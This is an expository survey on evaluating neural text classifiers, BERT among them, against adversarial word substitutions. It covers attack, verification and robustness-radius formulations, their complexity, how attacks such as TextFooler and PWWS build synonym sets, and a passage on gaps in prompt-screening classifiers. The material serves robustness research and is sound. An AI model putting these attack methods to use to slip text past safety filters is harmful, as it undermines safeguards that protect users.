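# Attack, verification and robustness radius: three ways to evaluate a text classifier against word substitutions

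## Word substitutions and the three questions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort news by topic or mark film reviews as positive or negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and swapping a few words for synonyms can change the label they assign, even when a human reader sees no change in meaning. Researchers call such a swap a word substitution.

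Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a neural network that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. One review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the network labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack program then changed five words. "Terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The network labelled the new version positive with 59.8% confidence. By contrast, when 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched that of the originals.

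Models newer than those of 2018 still have this weakness. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacked several well-known pre-trained classifiers by replacing words. In the most successful case, their attack cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. This was a harsh test, because the attack changed almost twice as many words as the two older attacks they compared it with and set no limit on how much the meaning could change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, cite recent work in which altered inputs also misled large language models used as classifiers.

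We can ask three questions about how a classifier handles word substitutions in a given text. The attack problem is whether anyone can find a substitution that produces a wrong label. The verification problem is whether anyone can prove that no such substitution exists. The robustness-radius problem is how many words an attacker can replace, in any combination, before a wrong label becomes possible.

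### Scores, labels and distances

Write *X* for a text of *n* words and *y* for its true label. A classifier *F* first gives every possible label *c* a number, the confidence score $F_c(X)$, and then returns the label with the highest score:

$$F(X) = \arg\max_c F_c(X)$$

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the first stage the soft classifier and the second the hard classifier. With two labels, the sign of the difference between the two scores gives the label. With three or more labels, the winning score can be below 50%. Alzantot's team also attacked a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the second read "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The network classified the second as following from the first, with 86% confidence.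 Changing "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence changed the label to "contradiction" with only 43% confidence, which was still higher than the score for either of the other labels.

All three questions consider only the predicted label. With two labels, a substitution that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 78% to 51% still leaves the prediction correct. But an attacker who can see the scores can use them to tell whether the search is getting closer to changing the label.

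For each position *i* in the text, the substitution set $S(X, i)$ contains the words an attacker may use there, including the original word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Because the set includes the original word, the attacker can choose to leave it unchanged, and a word with no acceptable synonym has a set of size one.

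The perturbation space $\Omega(X)$ is the set of all texts that result from choosing one word out of each substitution set. Its size is the product of the sizes of the sets:

$$|\Omega(X)| = |S(X,1)| \times |S(X,2)| \times \dots \times |S(X,n)|$$

With the substitution sets that Jia and colleagues used, the median IMDB review had 10^31 possible versions, and the review with the most had 10^271.

An attacker with the whole perturbation space can replace every replaceable word at once. Often an evaluator wants to know about smaller changes, and for that one needs a distance. The usual choice is the number of positions at which two texts differ, known as the Hamming distance or L0 distance:

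$$\|X' - X\|_0 = \text{the number of positions } i \text{ with } w'_i \neq w_i$$

The number of replaced words is a crude measure, because replacing "superb" with "excellent" counts the same as replacing it with "fine". But anyone can check it by counting.

A budget *r* is the largest number of words the attacker may replace. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write the space within budget *r* as

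$$\Omega_r(X) = \{X' \in \Omega(X) : \|X' - X\|_0 \le r\}$$

It contains only the original text when the budget is 0, and it is the whole perturbation space when the budget is *m*, the number of replaceable words. Some papers give the budget as a percentage of the text's length. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a review, which is a budget of two for a ten-word text.

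An adversarial example is a text $X'$ in the perturbation space with $F(X') \neq y$, where the classifier labelled the original text correctly, so $F(X) = y$. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introduction to the open-source attack library TextAttack, defines the term more broadly as any input designed to fool a model, including one written from scratch. The library itself only searches for altered versions of existing texts, and it skips every text that the classifier already gets wrong.

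Some papers compare the new label with the true one, and others compare it with the label the classifier gave the original text. The two comparisons agree whenever the original label was correct, so the choice matters only if the evaluation includes texts that the classifier mislabelled before any substitution.

### The three formulas

The attack problem asks for a witness to this statement:

$$\exists X' \in \Omega_r(X) : F(X') \neq y$$

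In words: there exists a text in the space with a wrong label. A solution to the problem is the text itself.

The verification problem asks for a proof of this one:

$$\forall X' \in \Omega_r(X) : F(X') = y$$

For any one text, budget and collection of substitution sets, exactly one of two statements is true: some text in the space gets a wrong label, or all texts in the space keep the correct label. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) give the first as the attacker's goal and the second as the definition of a "certified robust" model. The second statement has hardly changed since. Bouri and colleagues (2026) use it without a budget, so every word may change at once. They fill the substitution sets with each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, which maps words to lists of numbers and places similar words close together.

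The robustness radius *R* is the largest budget for which the second statement holds:

$$R(X) = \max\{r \le m : F(X') = y \text{ for all } X' \in \Omega_r(X)\}$$

This definition relies on the spaces being nested. Every text within budget 2 is also within budget 3, so a classifier that is safe at 3 must also be safe at 2. As the budget grows, the classifier changes from safe to unsafe only once, and *R* is the largest safe budget.

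All this can be restated in terms of the worst case. The margin of a text is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. Ignoring ties, the classifier labels the text correctly when the margin is above zero. The verification statement therefore holds when the lowest margin in $\Omega_r(X)$ is above zero, and the attack statement holds when it is not. Jia and colleagues also use the worst case, but they take the highest loss (a number that measures error) over all allowed versions of a text. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the classifier is robust at that text exactly when the highest loss is 0.

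### An example with 27 texts

Suppose a toy classifier calls a review positive whenever its score is above 0, and gives the review "The acting was superb, the plot gripping, the ending moving." a score of +1.0. Three of the review's ten words have substitutes, and each substitute shifts the score by a fixed amount.

| Original word | First substitute | Second substitute |
|---|---|---|
| superb | fine (−0.7) | excellent (−0.2) |
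| gripping | absorbing (−0.5) | riveting (+0.2) |
| moving | touching (−0.4) | affecting (−0.1) |

Each of these three words has a substitution set of three words, including the original, and the other seven words have sets containing only the original. The perturbation space therefore contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 texts, few enough to check by hand.

One of the 27 texts is the original. Six differ from it in one word, because three words can be replaced and each has two substitutes. The most damaging single replacement is "fine", which lowers the score to +0.3. That is still positive, so no single replacement flips the label.

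Twelve texts differ from the original in two words, since there are three pairs of positions and four combinations of substitutes for each pair. Two replacements flip the label if they lower the score by at least 1.0 in total. Replacing "fine" and "absorbing" can lower it by 1.2, to −0.2, and replacing "fine" and "touching" can lower it by 1.1, to −0.1. The next largest drop is 0.9, from replacing "absorbing" and "touching", which leaves the score at +0.1 and the label unchanged.

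The remaining eight texts differ from the original in all three words, and three of them flip the classifier's label. "Fine, absorbing, touching" scores −0.6, "fine, absorbing, affecting" scores −0.3, and "excellent, absorbing, touching" scores −0.1.

| Words replaced | Texts | Lowest score | Texts labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.2 | 2 |
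| 3 | 8 | −0.6 | 3 |

No attack can succeed with a budget of 1, but one can with a budget of 2 or 3, for example by changing the text to "The acting was fine, the plot absorbing, the ending moving." Verification succeeds for *r* = 1, where the proof consists of checking seven texts (the original and the six at distance 1), and must fail for *r* = 2 and *r* = 3. The robustness radius *R* is therefore 1.

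The fourth quantity in the table is the robust share, the fraction of texts in the space that keep the correct label. Here it is 22/27, or about 81%. So a classifier can label most of the space correctly and still have a small radius.

At distance 3, "excellent, absorbing, touching" flips the label although no two of its three replacements would do so alone, so an attacker who tried at most two replacements would miss it. "Fine" and "touching" together are enough to flip the label, but adding "riveting" brings the score back up to +0.1. Replacing more words therefore does not always make a particular text worse for the classifier, but a larger budget adds texts to the space, so the worst text in it is at least as bad as before.

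The toy example is easier than a real case because it is small and because its shifts add up, so choosing the most damaging word at each position produces the worst text. In a neural network, the effect of one replacement generally depends on the words around it, so this method is not guaranteed to find the worst text.

The three formulas take the substitution sets as given, but a list of synonyms can contain words that change the meaning. "Fine" is fainter praise than "superb", so a classifier may be right to react to that swap. Wang and colleagues give an example they consider harmless, in which an airline's response to delayed flights changes from "thoughtful" to "polite". A language model then changes its verdict from positive to mixed, as many people would.

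### The radius and the nearest adversarial example

The minimal adversarial distance *d* is the smallest number of replacements that produces an adversarial example. In the example above *d* = 2. If *d* replacements are the fewest that can do harm, then *d* − 1 replacements never can, and so

$$R = d - 1$$

Some texts have no adversarial example anywhere in their perturbation space, so *d* is undefined for them. Every budget up to *m*, the number of replaceable words, is then safe, and by convention *R* = *m*.

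The toy review shows how the radius depends on the synonym list. Removing "fine" from the list as too weak a word leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 texts, of which only "excellent, absorbing, touching" still flips, so *d* rises to 3 and *R* to 2. Removing "absorbing" as well leaves twelve texts, and because the lowest score among them is +0.4, none is an adversarial example. *R* is then 3, the number of words that still have substitutes. The radius went from 1 to 3 because the list got shorter, with no change to the classifier, and the final 3 means only that the attacker ran out of words to replace. A radius of 0 is also ambiguous on its own. Normally it means that one replacement is enough to flip the label, but a text with no replaceable words, which cannot be attacked at all, also has *R* = *m* = 0, so *m* is worth reporting next to *R*.

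The "minus one" is easy to overlook because an earlier definition of the radius didn't need it. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measure distance in the embedding space, where it varies continuously. They define the maximal safe radius both as the distance from the text to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, and as the largest distance within which the label stays the same. On a continuous scale these are the same number, because the safe region extends to the boundary.

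In *TextVerifier*, Sun and Ruan (2023) measure distance by the number of replaced words. They first define the maximal safe radius as the largest radius with no adversarial example inside it, then say that the minimum distance to an adversarial example can be regarded as the same thing. Because the number of replaced words is always a whole number, the two definitions differ by one. For the toy review, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. Anyone comparing radii from different papers has to check which definition each paper uses and, if they differ, subtract one from the minimum distance.

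The meaning of *R* also varies between papers. Yang and colleagues use it for the largest safe radius, as this report does, and use a small *r* for any safe radius. Ye and colleagues use *R* for the attacker's budget, which they set to the length of the sentence in their experiments. In their notation, "*R* = 200" would mean that an attacker may change all the words of a 200-word review, and would not indicate how many changes the classifier can withstand.

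## What each answer implies and what it costs to compute

The attack problem asks for a text, the verification problem for a proof and the robustness-radius problem for a number. Yang and colleagues, who posted their paper in January 2022 and published it at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2023, add a question about quantity and sort all four by type:

- Satisfaction: find an adversarial example in the space. This is the attack problem.
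- Optimization: find the adversarial example with the fewest replacements. Their number is the minimal adversarial distance *d*, and *R* = *d* − 1, so this is the robustness-radius problem.
- Proving: show that the space contains no adversarial example. This is the verification problem.
- Counting: work out how many adversarial examples the space contains. The count also gives the robust share.

Most earlier research, they complained, had dealt only with satisfaction, although the outcome of one attack reveals little about the rest of the space.

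### Bounds on the radius

An adversarial example with *k* replacements proves that *R* is at most *k* − 1, because budget *k* and every larger budget are unsafe. Here *k* is the number of words actually changed, so if an attacker may change ten words and succeeds by changing four, *R* is at most 3.

Undoing replacements one at a time can tighten this bound. In the toy review, "fine, absorbing, touching" changes three words and flips the label, so *R* is at most 2. Restoring "moving" leaves the score negative, at −0.2, so two replacements are enough and *R* is at most 1. This method does not always reach the true value of *R*. An evaluator who had found only "excellent, absorbing, touching" would still have a bound of *R* ≤ 2, because all three of its replacements are needed to flip the label.

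A certificate at budget *r* shows that *R* is at least *r*. If an attack has succeeded with six replacements and a verifier has certified budget 2, then *R* is 2, 3, 4 or 5. Showing that *R* is exactly 5 requires both a certificate for budget 5 and an adversarial example with six replacements (or just the certificate, if the text has only five replaceable words).

Both bounds depend on the substitution sets. Adding words to the sets leaves an adversarial example valid, but removing words may not. The reverse is true of a certificate.

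A failed attack proves nothing about *R* unless it tried every text in the space. In experiments finished in January 2021, Yang and colleagues ran several attacks on 956 short film reviews that BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, had labelled correctly. TextFooler, an existing attack, changed BERT's label for 323 of them. The team's own attack changed the label for 621, using the same substitution sets and the same limit on the number of changes. So at least 298 of the reviews on which TextFooler failed had an adversarial example that it missed.

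Failed proofs are just as uninformative. An incomplete verifier is reliable when it answers "certified", but it may answer "unknown" for a robust text, so an "unknown" does not narrow the possible values of *R*.

### From yes and no to a number

An evaluator who can get a reliable yes or no at every budget can work out *R* exactly. Every safe budget is smaller than every unsafe one, so the evaluator can use binary search, asking about the middle of the remaining range each time and discarding half of it. A text with 100 replaceable words needs at most seven questions. The toy review needs two, which show that budget 2 is unsafe and budget 1 is safe, so *R* = 1.

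Yang and colleagues asked about each budget from 1 to 4 for a sample of the film reviews. Their program tried all the texts within a budget until it found an adversarial example or ran out of texts, so it never had to answer "unknown". The results for BERT were:

| Budget | Adversarial example found | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 32.5% |

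Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the share of reviews at each radius. *R* was 0 for 20% of the reviews, 1 for another 20%, 2 for 16.5% and 3 for 11%. It was at least 4 for the remaining 32.5%, but the experiment did not determine the exact values.

Conversely, we can use *R* to answer every yes/no question about a budget, since a budget is safe exactly when it is no larger than *R*. *R* does not identify an adversarial example, but we can find one by asking more yes/no questions. In the toy review, we fix the first replaceable word as "fine" and ask whether an adversarial example with at most two replacements still exists. It does, so we keep "fine" and try the options for the next word in the same way. Once every word is fixed, the text is an adversarial example.

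Exact counts of the mislabelled texts at each budget would answer all three questions, because the first budget with a count above zero is *R* + 1. But knowing *R* gives little information about the counts. The classifier mislabels two of the toy review's twelve texts with two replacements, and the radius would still be 1 if it mislabelled all twelve.

### Why a proof is harder to check than an attack

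Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, here the text, its substitution sets and the classifier. They usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Checking every text that the substitutions can produce takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra word with two substitutes triples the number of texts.

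Yang and colleagues give each of the four problems a class, on the assumption that the network can be of any kind:

| Problem | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | NP | If the answer is yes, some piece of evidence allows a quick check |
| Verification | coNP | If the answer is no, some piece of evidence allows a quick check |
| Robustness radius | NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem in NP |
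| Counting | #P-hard | At least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP |

An adversarial example is evidence for a "yes" to the attack problem. Anyone can check it in polynomial time by confirming that each word belongs to the right substitution set, counting the replacements and running the classifier once. The same text is evidence for a "no" to the verification problem. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use this relationship in a more general setting, where fixing some features of an input guarantees its label exactly when no change to the remaining features can alter it.

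A "yes" to the verification problem is a claim about every text in the space. The median IMDB review in Jia and colleagues' experiments has 10^31 versions, and a computer that classified a million texts per second would need about 300 million billion years to try them all. A proof can be shorter if it covers many texts at once. But if every robust network had a proof of robustness that was short and quick to check, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. In practice, as Yang and colleagues point out, when a program reports that it found no adversarial example, it is hard to tell whether none exists or the program has a bug.

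Membership in NP or coNP only sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, because both classes also contain every yes/no problem that is easy to solve. To show that a problem is hard, one has to prove that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Problems with this property are called NP-complete in NP and coNP-complete in coNP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, is NP-complete. The difficulty is that each unit has two cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs can split into as many as $2^n$ cases. Yang and colleagues cite the same paper for placing verification in coNP. The two labels are compatible because Katz's team ask whether an input that violates the property exists, and Yang's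 team ask whether none does.

Katz and colleagues allow inputs to be any real numbers within a range, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore has to prove that an algorithm can settle robustness questions about ReLU networks at all, and does so by translating the network into formulas of linear arithmetic. Word substitutions produce a finite number of texts, so trying every text always works in principle, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

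### The minimum-change problem

The closest match to word substitution comes from research on explaining a model's decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider classifiers whose inputs are lists of zeros and ones. They ask whether changing at most *k* entries of a given input can flip the classifier's label. If 0 stands for the original word at each position and 1 for its only substitute, this is the same as asking whether an adversarial example exists within budget *k*.

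They prove that this problem is NP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, called vertex cover: given some points and lines between them, can one choose *k* points so that every line has a chosen point at one end? The proof has three steps:

1. Give the network one input per point, where 1 means "chosen" and 0 means "not chosen".
2. Build the network so that it outputs 1 if every line has a chosen end, and 0 otherwise. ReLUs can do this because they can imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".
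3. Start with all inputs at 0. No point is chosen, so the output is 0, and changing *k* inputs can flip it only if *k* points are enough to cover all the lines.

A triangle has three points and three lines. One point leaves a line uncovered, but any two points cover all three, so *d* = 2 and *R* = 1. With many points and lines, the smallest cover is much harder to find, and a fast method for computing the radius of any neural network would also solve vertex cover fast. The word version is therefore hard even when each word has only one synonym. Barceló and colleagues add that the problem is already hard for networks with a few layers.

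For perceptrons, which are single-layer networks, the same problem takes only linear time. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues rank the inputs by how far changing each one would push the total towards the other label, change the top *k* (leaving out any that would push it away from that label), and check the label once. If the label has not flipped, no other choice of *k* changes can flip it.

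This greedy method works because the total damage is the sum of the individual effects. In any other set of *k* changes, replacing one with a more damaging change that the set lacks raises the total by the difference between the two, whatever the other changes are. The *k* most damaging changes therefore do the most damage possible, so one check produces either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

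The method also works for the toy classifier if the most damaging substitute for each word is picked before the words are ranked. This gives *R* = 1 without searching through the 27 texts. In the triangle network, however, the value of choosing a point depends on which other points are chosen, so the swapping argument fails.

Barceló and colleagues also classify two related problems. One corresponds to verification with no limit on the budget, and the other to counting. Their third type of model generalises decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes/no tests.

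| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can *k* changes flip the label? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do all versions keep the label? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many versions get a given label? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting is hard even for perceptrons, whose radius is easy to compute, because the total depends on every combination of substitutions, not only the worst one. A polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the count for perceptrons to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks, but random sampling can estimate the robust share to within a fixed margin.

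### What "hard" means in practice

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that in November 2026 he was 96% confident that none exists.

Such problems do not necessarily need exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs exponential time. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. This has not made verification any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

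Hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. Katz and colleagues' solver proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Exact solvers for the robustness radius also depend on the network being easier than the worst case. A small budget makes verification easier too. Yang and colleagues prove that verification takes polynomial time when the budget is a fixed number.

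### Choosing a question

A developer looking for bugs only needs to solve the attack problem, since each adversarial example is a reproducible bug. A guarantee for a deployed filter requires verification. Certifying a test set is not enough, because each certificate covers only one text and its variants, so the filter has to certify new texts as they arrive. The true labels of these texts are unknown, so a certificate guarantees only that substitutions within the budget will not change the label the filter gave.

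Ranking two models by how often one attack fools them can favor a model that merely happens to resist that attack. Ranking them by radius avoids this if both are tested on the same texts with the same substitution sets. When exact radii take too much computation, bounds are enough to compare the models on a text if the bounds don't overlap. For example, a model with a radius of at least 3 on a text is more robust on that text than one with a radius of at most 2.

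Even then, the ranking can depend on the data and on the question. Yang and colleagues compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network. On the short film reviews, 80% of texts withstood any single replacement with BERT and 64% with the BiLSTM. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the BiLSTM did better, with 43% against 29% for BERT. But BERT had the higher robust share on both datasets.

The robust share is the better guide to ordinary rewording, because most writers are not searching for a combination that fools the classifier. If a writer picked one of the toy review's 27 versions at random, the classifier would mislabel it about 19% of the time. Real writers prefer some synonyms to others, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

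| Need | Problem to solve | Useful answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Attack | A text with a wrong label | Whether texts that survived are safe |
| Guaranteeing a deployed filter | Verification | A certificate for each incoming text at the promised budget | What happens with larger budgets or other substitutes |
| Ranking two models | Robustness radius | *R* for both models on the same texts, or bounds that do not overlap | How common adversarial examples are beyond *R* |
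| Predicting behaviour under ordinary wording changes | Counting | The robust share, exact or estimated | Whether a determined attacker would succeed |

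## Defining which substitutions count

An evaluator has to fix the substitution sets before asking any of the three questions, because each answer holds only for the space those sets create. One bad entry can reverse an answer. In the toy review, checking seven texts was enough to certify budget 1. Suppose the program that collects synonyms also lists "poor" as a substitute for "superb", and that "poor" lowers the score by 1.6. The space within budget 1 now has an eighth text, in which "poor" replaces "superb", and its score is −0.6. If the evaluator accepts this substitution, the text counts as an adversarial example. Budget 1 is no longer safe and *R* drops from 1 to 0, even though the classifier should give a less favourable review a lower score.

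Most evaluators build the sets in two steps. They collect candidates from some source and then filter out the unsuitable ones.

### Where the candidates come from

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, and its synonym is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", but for the sense of pushing for something, so they don't fit the review. The attack program PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense. Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of 26,600 replacements PWWS had made in news texts were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.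 These shares are approximate because a program determined the senses.

HowNet, another hand-built database, describes each word sense with basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words are interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Words for different things of the same kind can meet that condition, so the candidates can include words that are not synonyms.

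A third source of substitutions is word embeddings, from which an evaluator takes the words whose vectors are nearest to the original word's. Ordinary embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so antonyms such as "good" and "bad" are often near each other. Researchers therefore use counter-fitting, which adjusts the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

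The fourth source is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences. The evaluator takes the words the model ranks highest at a given position, with the original word either hidden or left visible. These predictions usually fit the grammar and the topic, but they may change the meaning. In "The acting was ...", for example, "terrible" fits as well as "superb".

Chiang and Lee also counted what the last two sources contribute. For words that an attack had replaced in news texts, they collected 30 candidates each and compared them with WordNet. The averages were:

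| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

WordNet is a strict standard, and nobody rated the words in the last column, so some of them may be acceptable. Still, most words in an unfiltered list from any of these sources would not appear as synonyms in any dictionary.

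### What the filters remove

A part-of-speech filter allows only nouns to replace nouns, verbs to replace verbs and so on. A word-similarity filter sets a minimum for the cosine between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A sentence-similarity filter uses a neural network called a sentence encoder to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, then sets a minimum for the cosine between them. A cap on the share of changed words is another form of budget.

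In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks against BERT. The last two columns give the percentage of each attack's attempts that flipped the label, on news texts and on Yelp reviews.

| Attack | Candidates | Main filters | News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest in a counter-fitted embedding | Word cosine at least 0.5, sentence cosine at least 0.878 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
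| PWWS | WordNet | None | 65.0 | 92.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 from a masked language model | Sentence cosine at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4 | 93.5 |
| BAE | 50 from a masked language model | Sentence cosine at least 0.936 | 14.3 | 31.5 |

BERT-Attack and BAE are similar, and Hauser's team identify the stricter sentence filter in one of them as the notable difference. A reader who didn't know about this difference might take the success rates to mean that BERT resists one attack and is vulnerable to the other. Loose filters are still in use. The 2026 attack by Singh and colleagues takes its substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding, has no part-of-speech filter, and may change any word except very common ones such as "the" and "and".

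The filters are also less reliable than their thresholds suggest. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. Because the last score is below chance, raising the threshold favours swaps such as "recommend" to "recommends" over real synonyms.

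Sentence encoders did worse. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, the similarity scores mostly stayed above 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the scores about as much as synonyms did. Chiang and Lee also tested LanguageTool, a grammar checker that some attacks use as a filter. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

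Some adversarial examples are therefore failures of the filter, not the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes studying this possibility by attacking the filters directly. But the filters help on average. Hauser's team found that human raters were more likely to accept a replacement when either similarity score was higher.

### Why verification needs fixed lists

An evaluator can apply a word-similarity filter in advance, one word at a time, and store a list of allowed substitutes for each position. A sentence-similarity filter requires the complete altered text, so whether "fine" may replace "superb" can depend on which word, if any, replaces "gripping".

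An attack can easily apply a sentence-similarity filter because it builds one text at a time, so it can run the encoder on that text and discard it if the similarity is too low. Verification is harder because the permitted texts are no longer all the combinations of permitted words. In the toy review, only two texts within budget 2 flip the label. One combines "fine" with "absorbing", and the other combines "fine" with "touching". Suppose the filter rejects both combinations but accepts each word alone. Budget 2 is then safe, but no set of word lists can describe the permitted texts, since lists that allow "fine" and "absorbing" separately also allow them together.

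A verifier can ignore the sentence filter and work with the larger space. Any certificate it produces is valid, because it covers every text the filter would accept. But the verifier may fail to certify the classifier because of a text the filter would have rejected, as it would here at budget 2.

After each replacement, TextFooler's sentence filter compares the new text with the previous version, not the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser's team made the filter compare every version with the original, at the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Under TextFooler's own rule, whether the filter allows a text may also depend on the order in which the attack replaces the words.

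Context-sensitive tools can still help build fixed lists. The evaluator can run a masked language model or a sentence encoder on the original text with one word changed at a time, then freeze the lists before the evaluation begins.

### Distance in words and distance in embedding space

Counting replaced words is one way to limit an attacker. The other is to limit how far the text's vectors may move. Write *x* for the list of word vectors that represents the original text. The ball of radius ε around it is

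$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

where *p* selects a way of measuring length. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, compare this ball with the set of points inside it that correspond to actual words. If the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the ball, it also does so for every real text in it. The converse fails, because almost all the points in the ball correspond to no text.

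As a one-dimensional example, suppose "good" lies at 0 and "nice" at 1, and the classifier is wrong only between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no words. Replacing "good" with "nice" is harmless, but any ball around "good" that reaches "nice" also contains points the classifier gets wrong. The largest safe ball has a radius of about 0.4 and contains no word except "good", so a correct proof that this ball is safe covers no substitutions.

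The number of words replaced and the distance in embedding space also rank changes differently. Replacing a single word can move the input far in embedding space. Many verification methods use a ball that limits each coordinate separately, and under that limit ten small moves count as no farther than one. An evaluator therefore can't convert a radius in embedding space into a number of words without checking which words lie inside it.

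Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call the mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. They represent each sentence by a single vector and measure how many reworded sentences fall inside the verified regions. Larger balls contain more of these sentences but are harder to verify. Boxes drawn around a sentence and its paraphrases, then rotated to fit them closely, did better on both counts.

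Even a well-fitted box can contain a sentence that belongs to a different class. In one of their examples, a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer that question. If a verified region contains both sentences, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

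Training a classifier to keep its label within small balls also does not reliably help with harder changes of wording. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 such networks for each design and tested them on negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. For one simple design, accuracy on mixed opinions fell from 47% to 29%. For another, accuracy on negation rose from 38% to 50%, which is still no better than chance.

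Defining which substitutions count remains an open problem. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied three classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts, and for all three, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through. The team could not turn those points back into prompts, so they had no text to use in an attack.

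### Whether the substitutions preserve meaning

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and reported that its substitutions preserved meaning, grammar and the labels people assign. Later studies contradicted these findings, partly because their human judges answered different questions.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked raters how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues' attack 2.70. The team then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2%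 to 5.3% on Yelp. The word threshold made the most difference; without it, the success rate on Yelp went back up to 74.6%.

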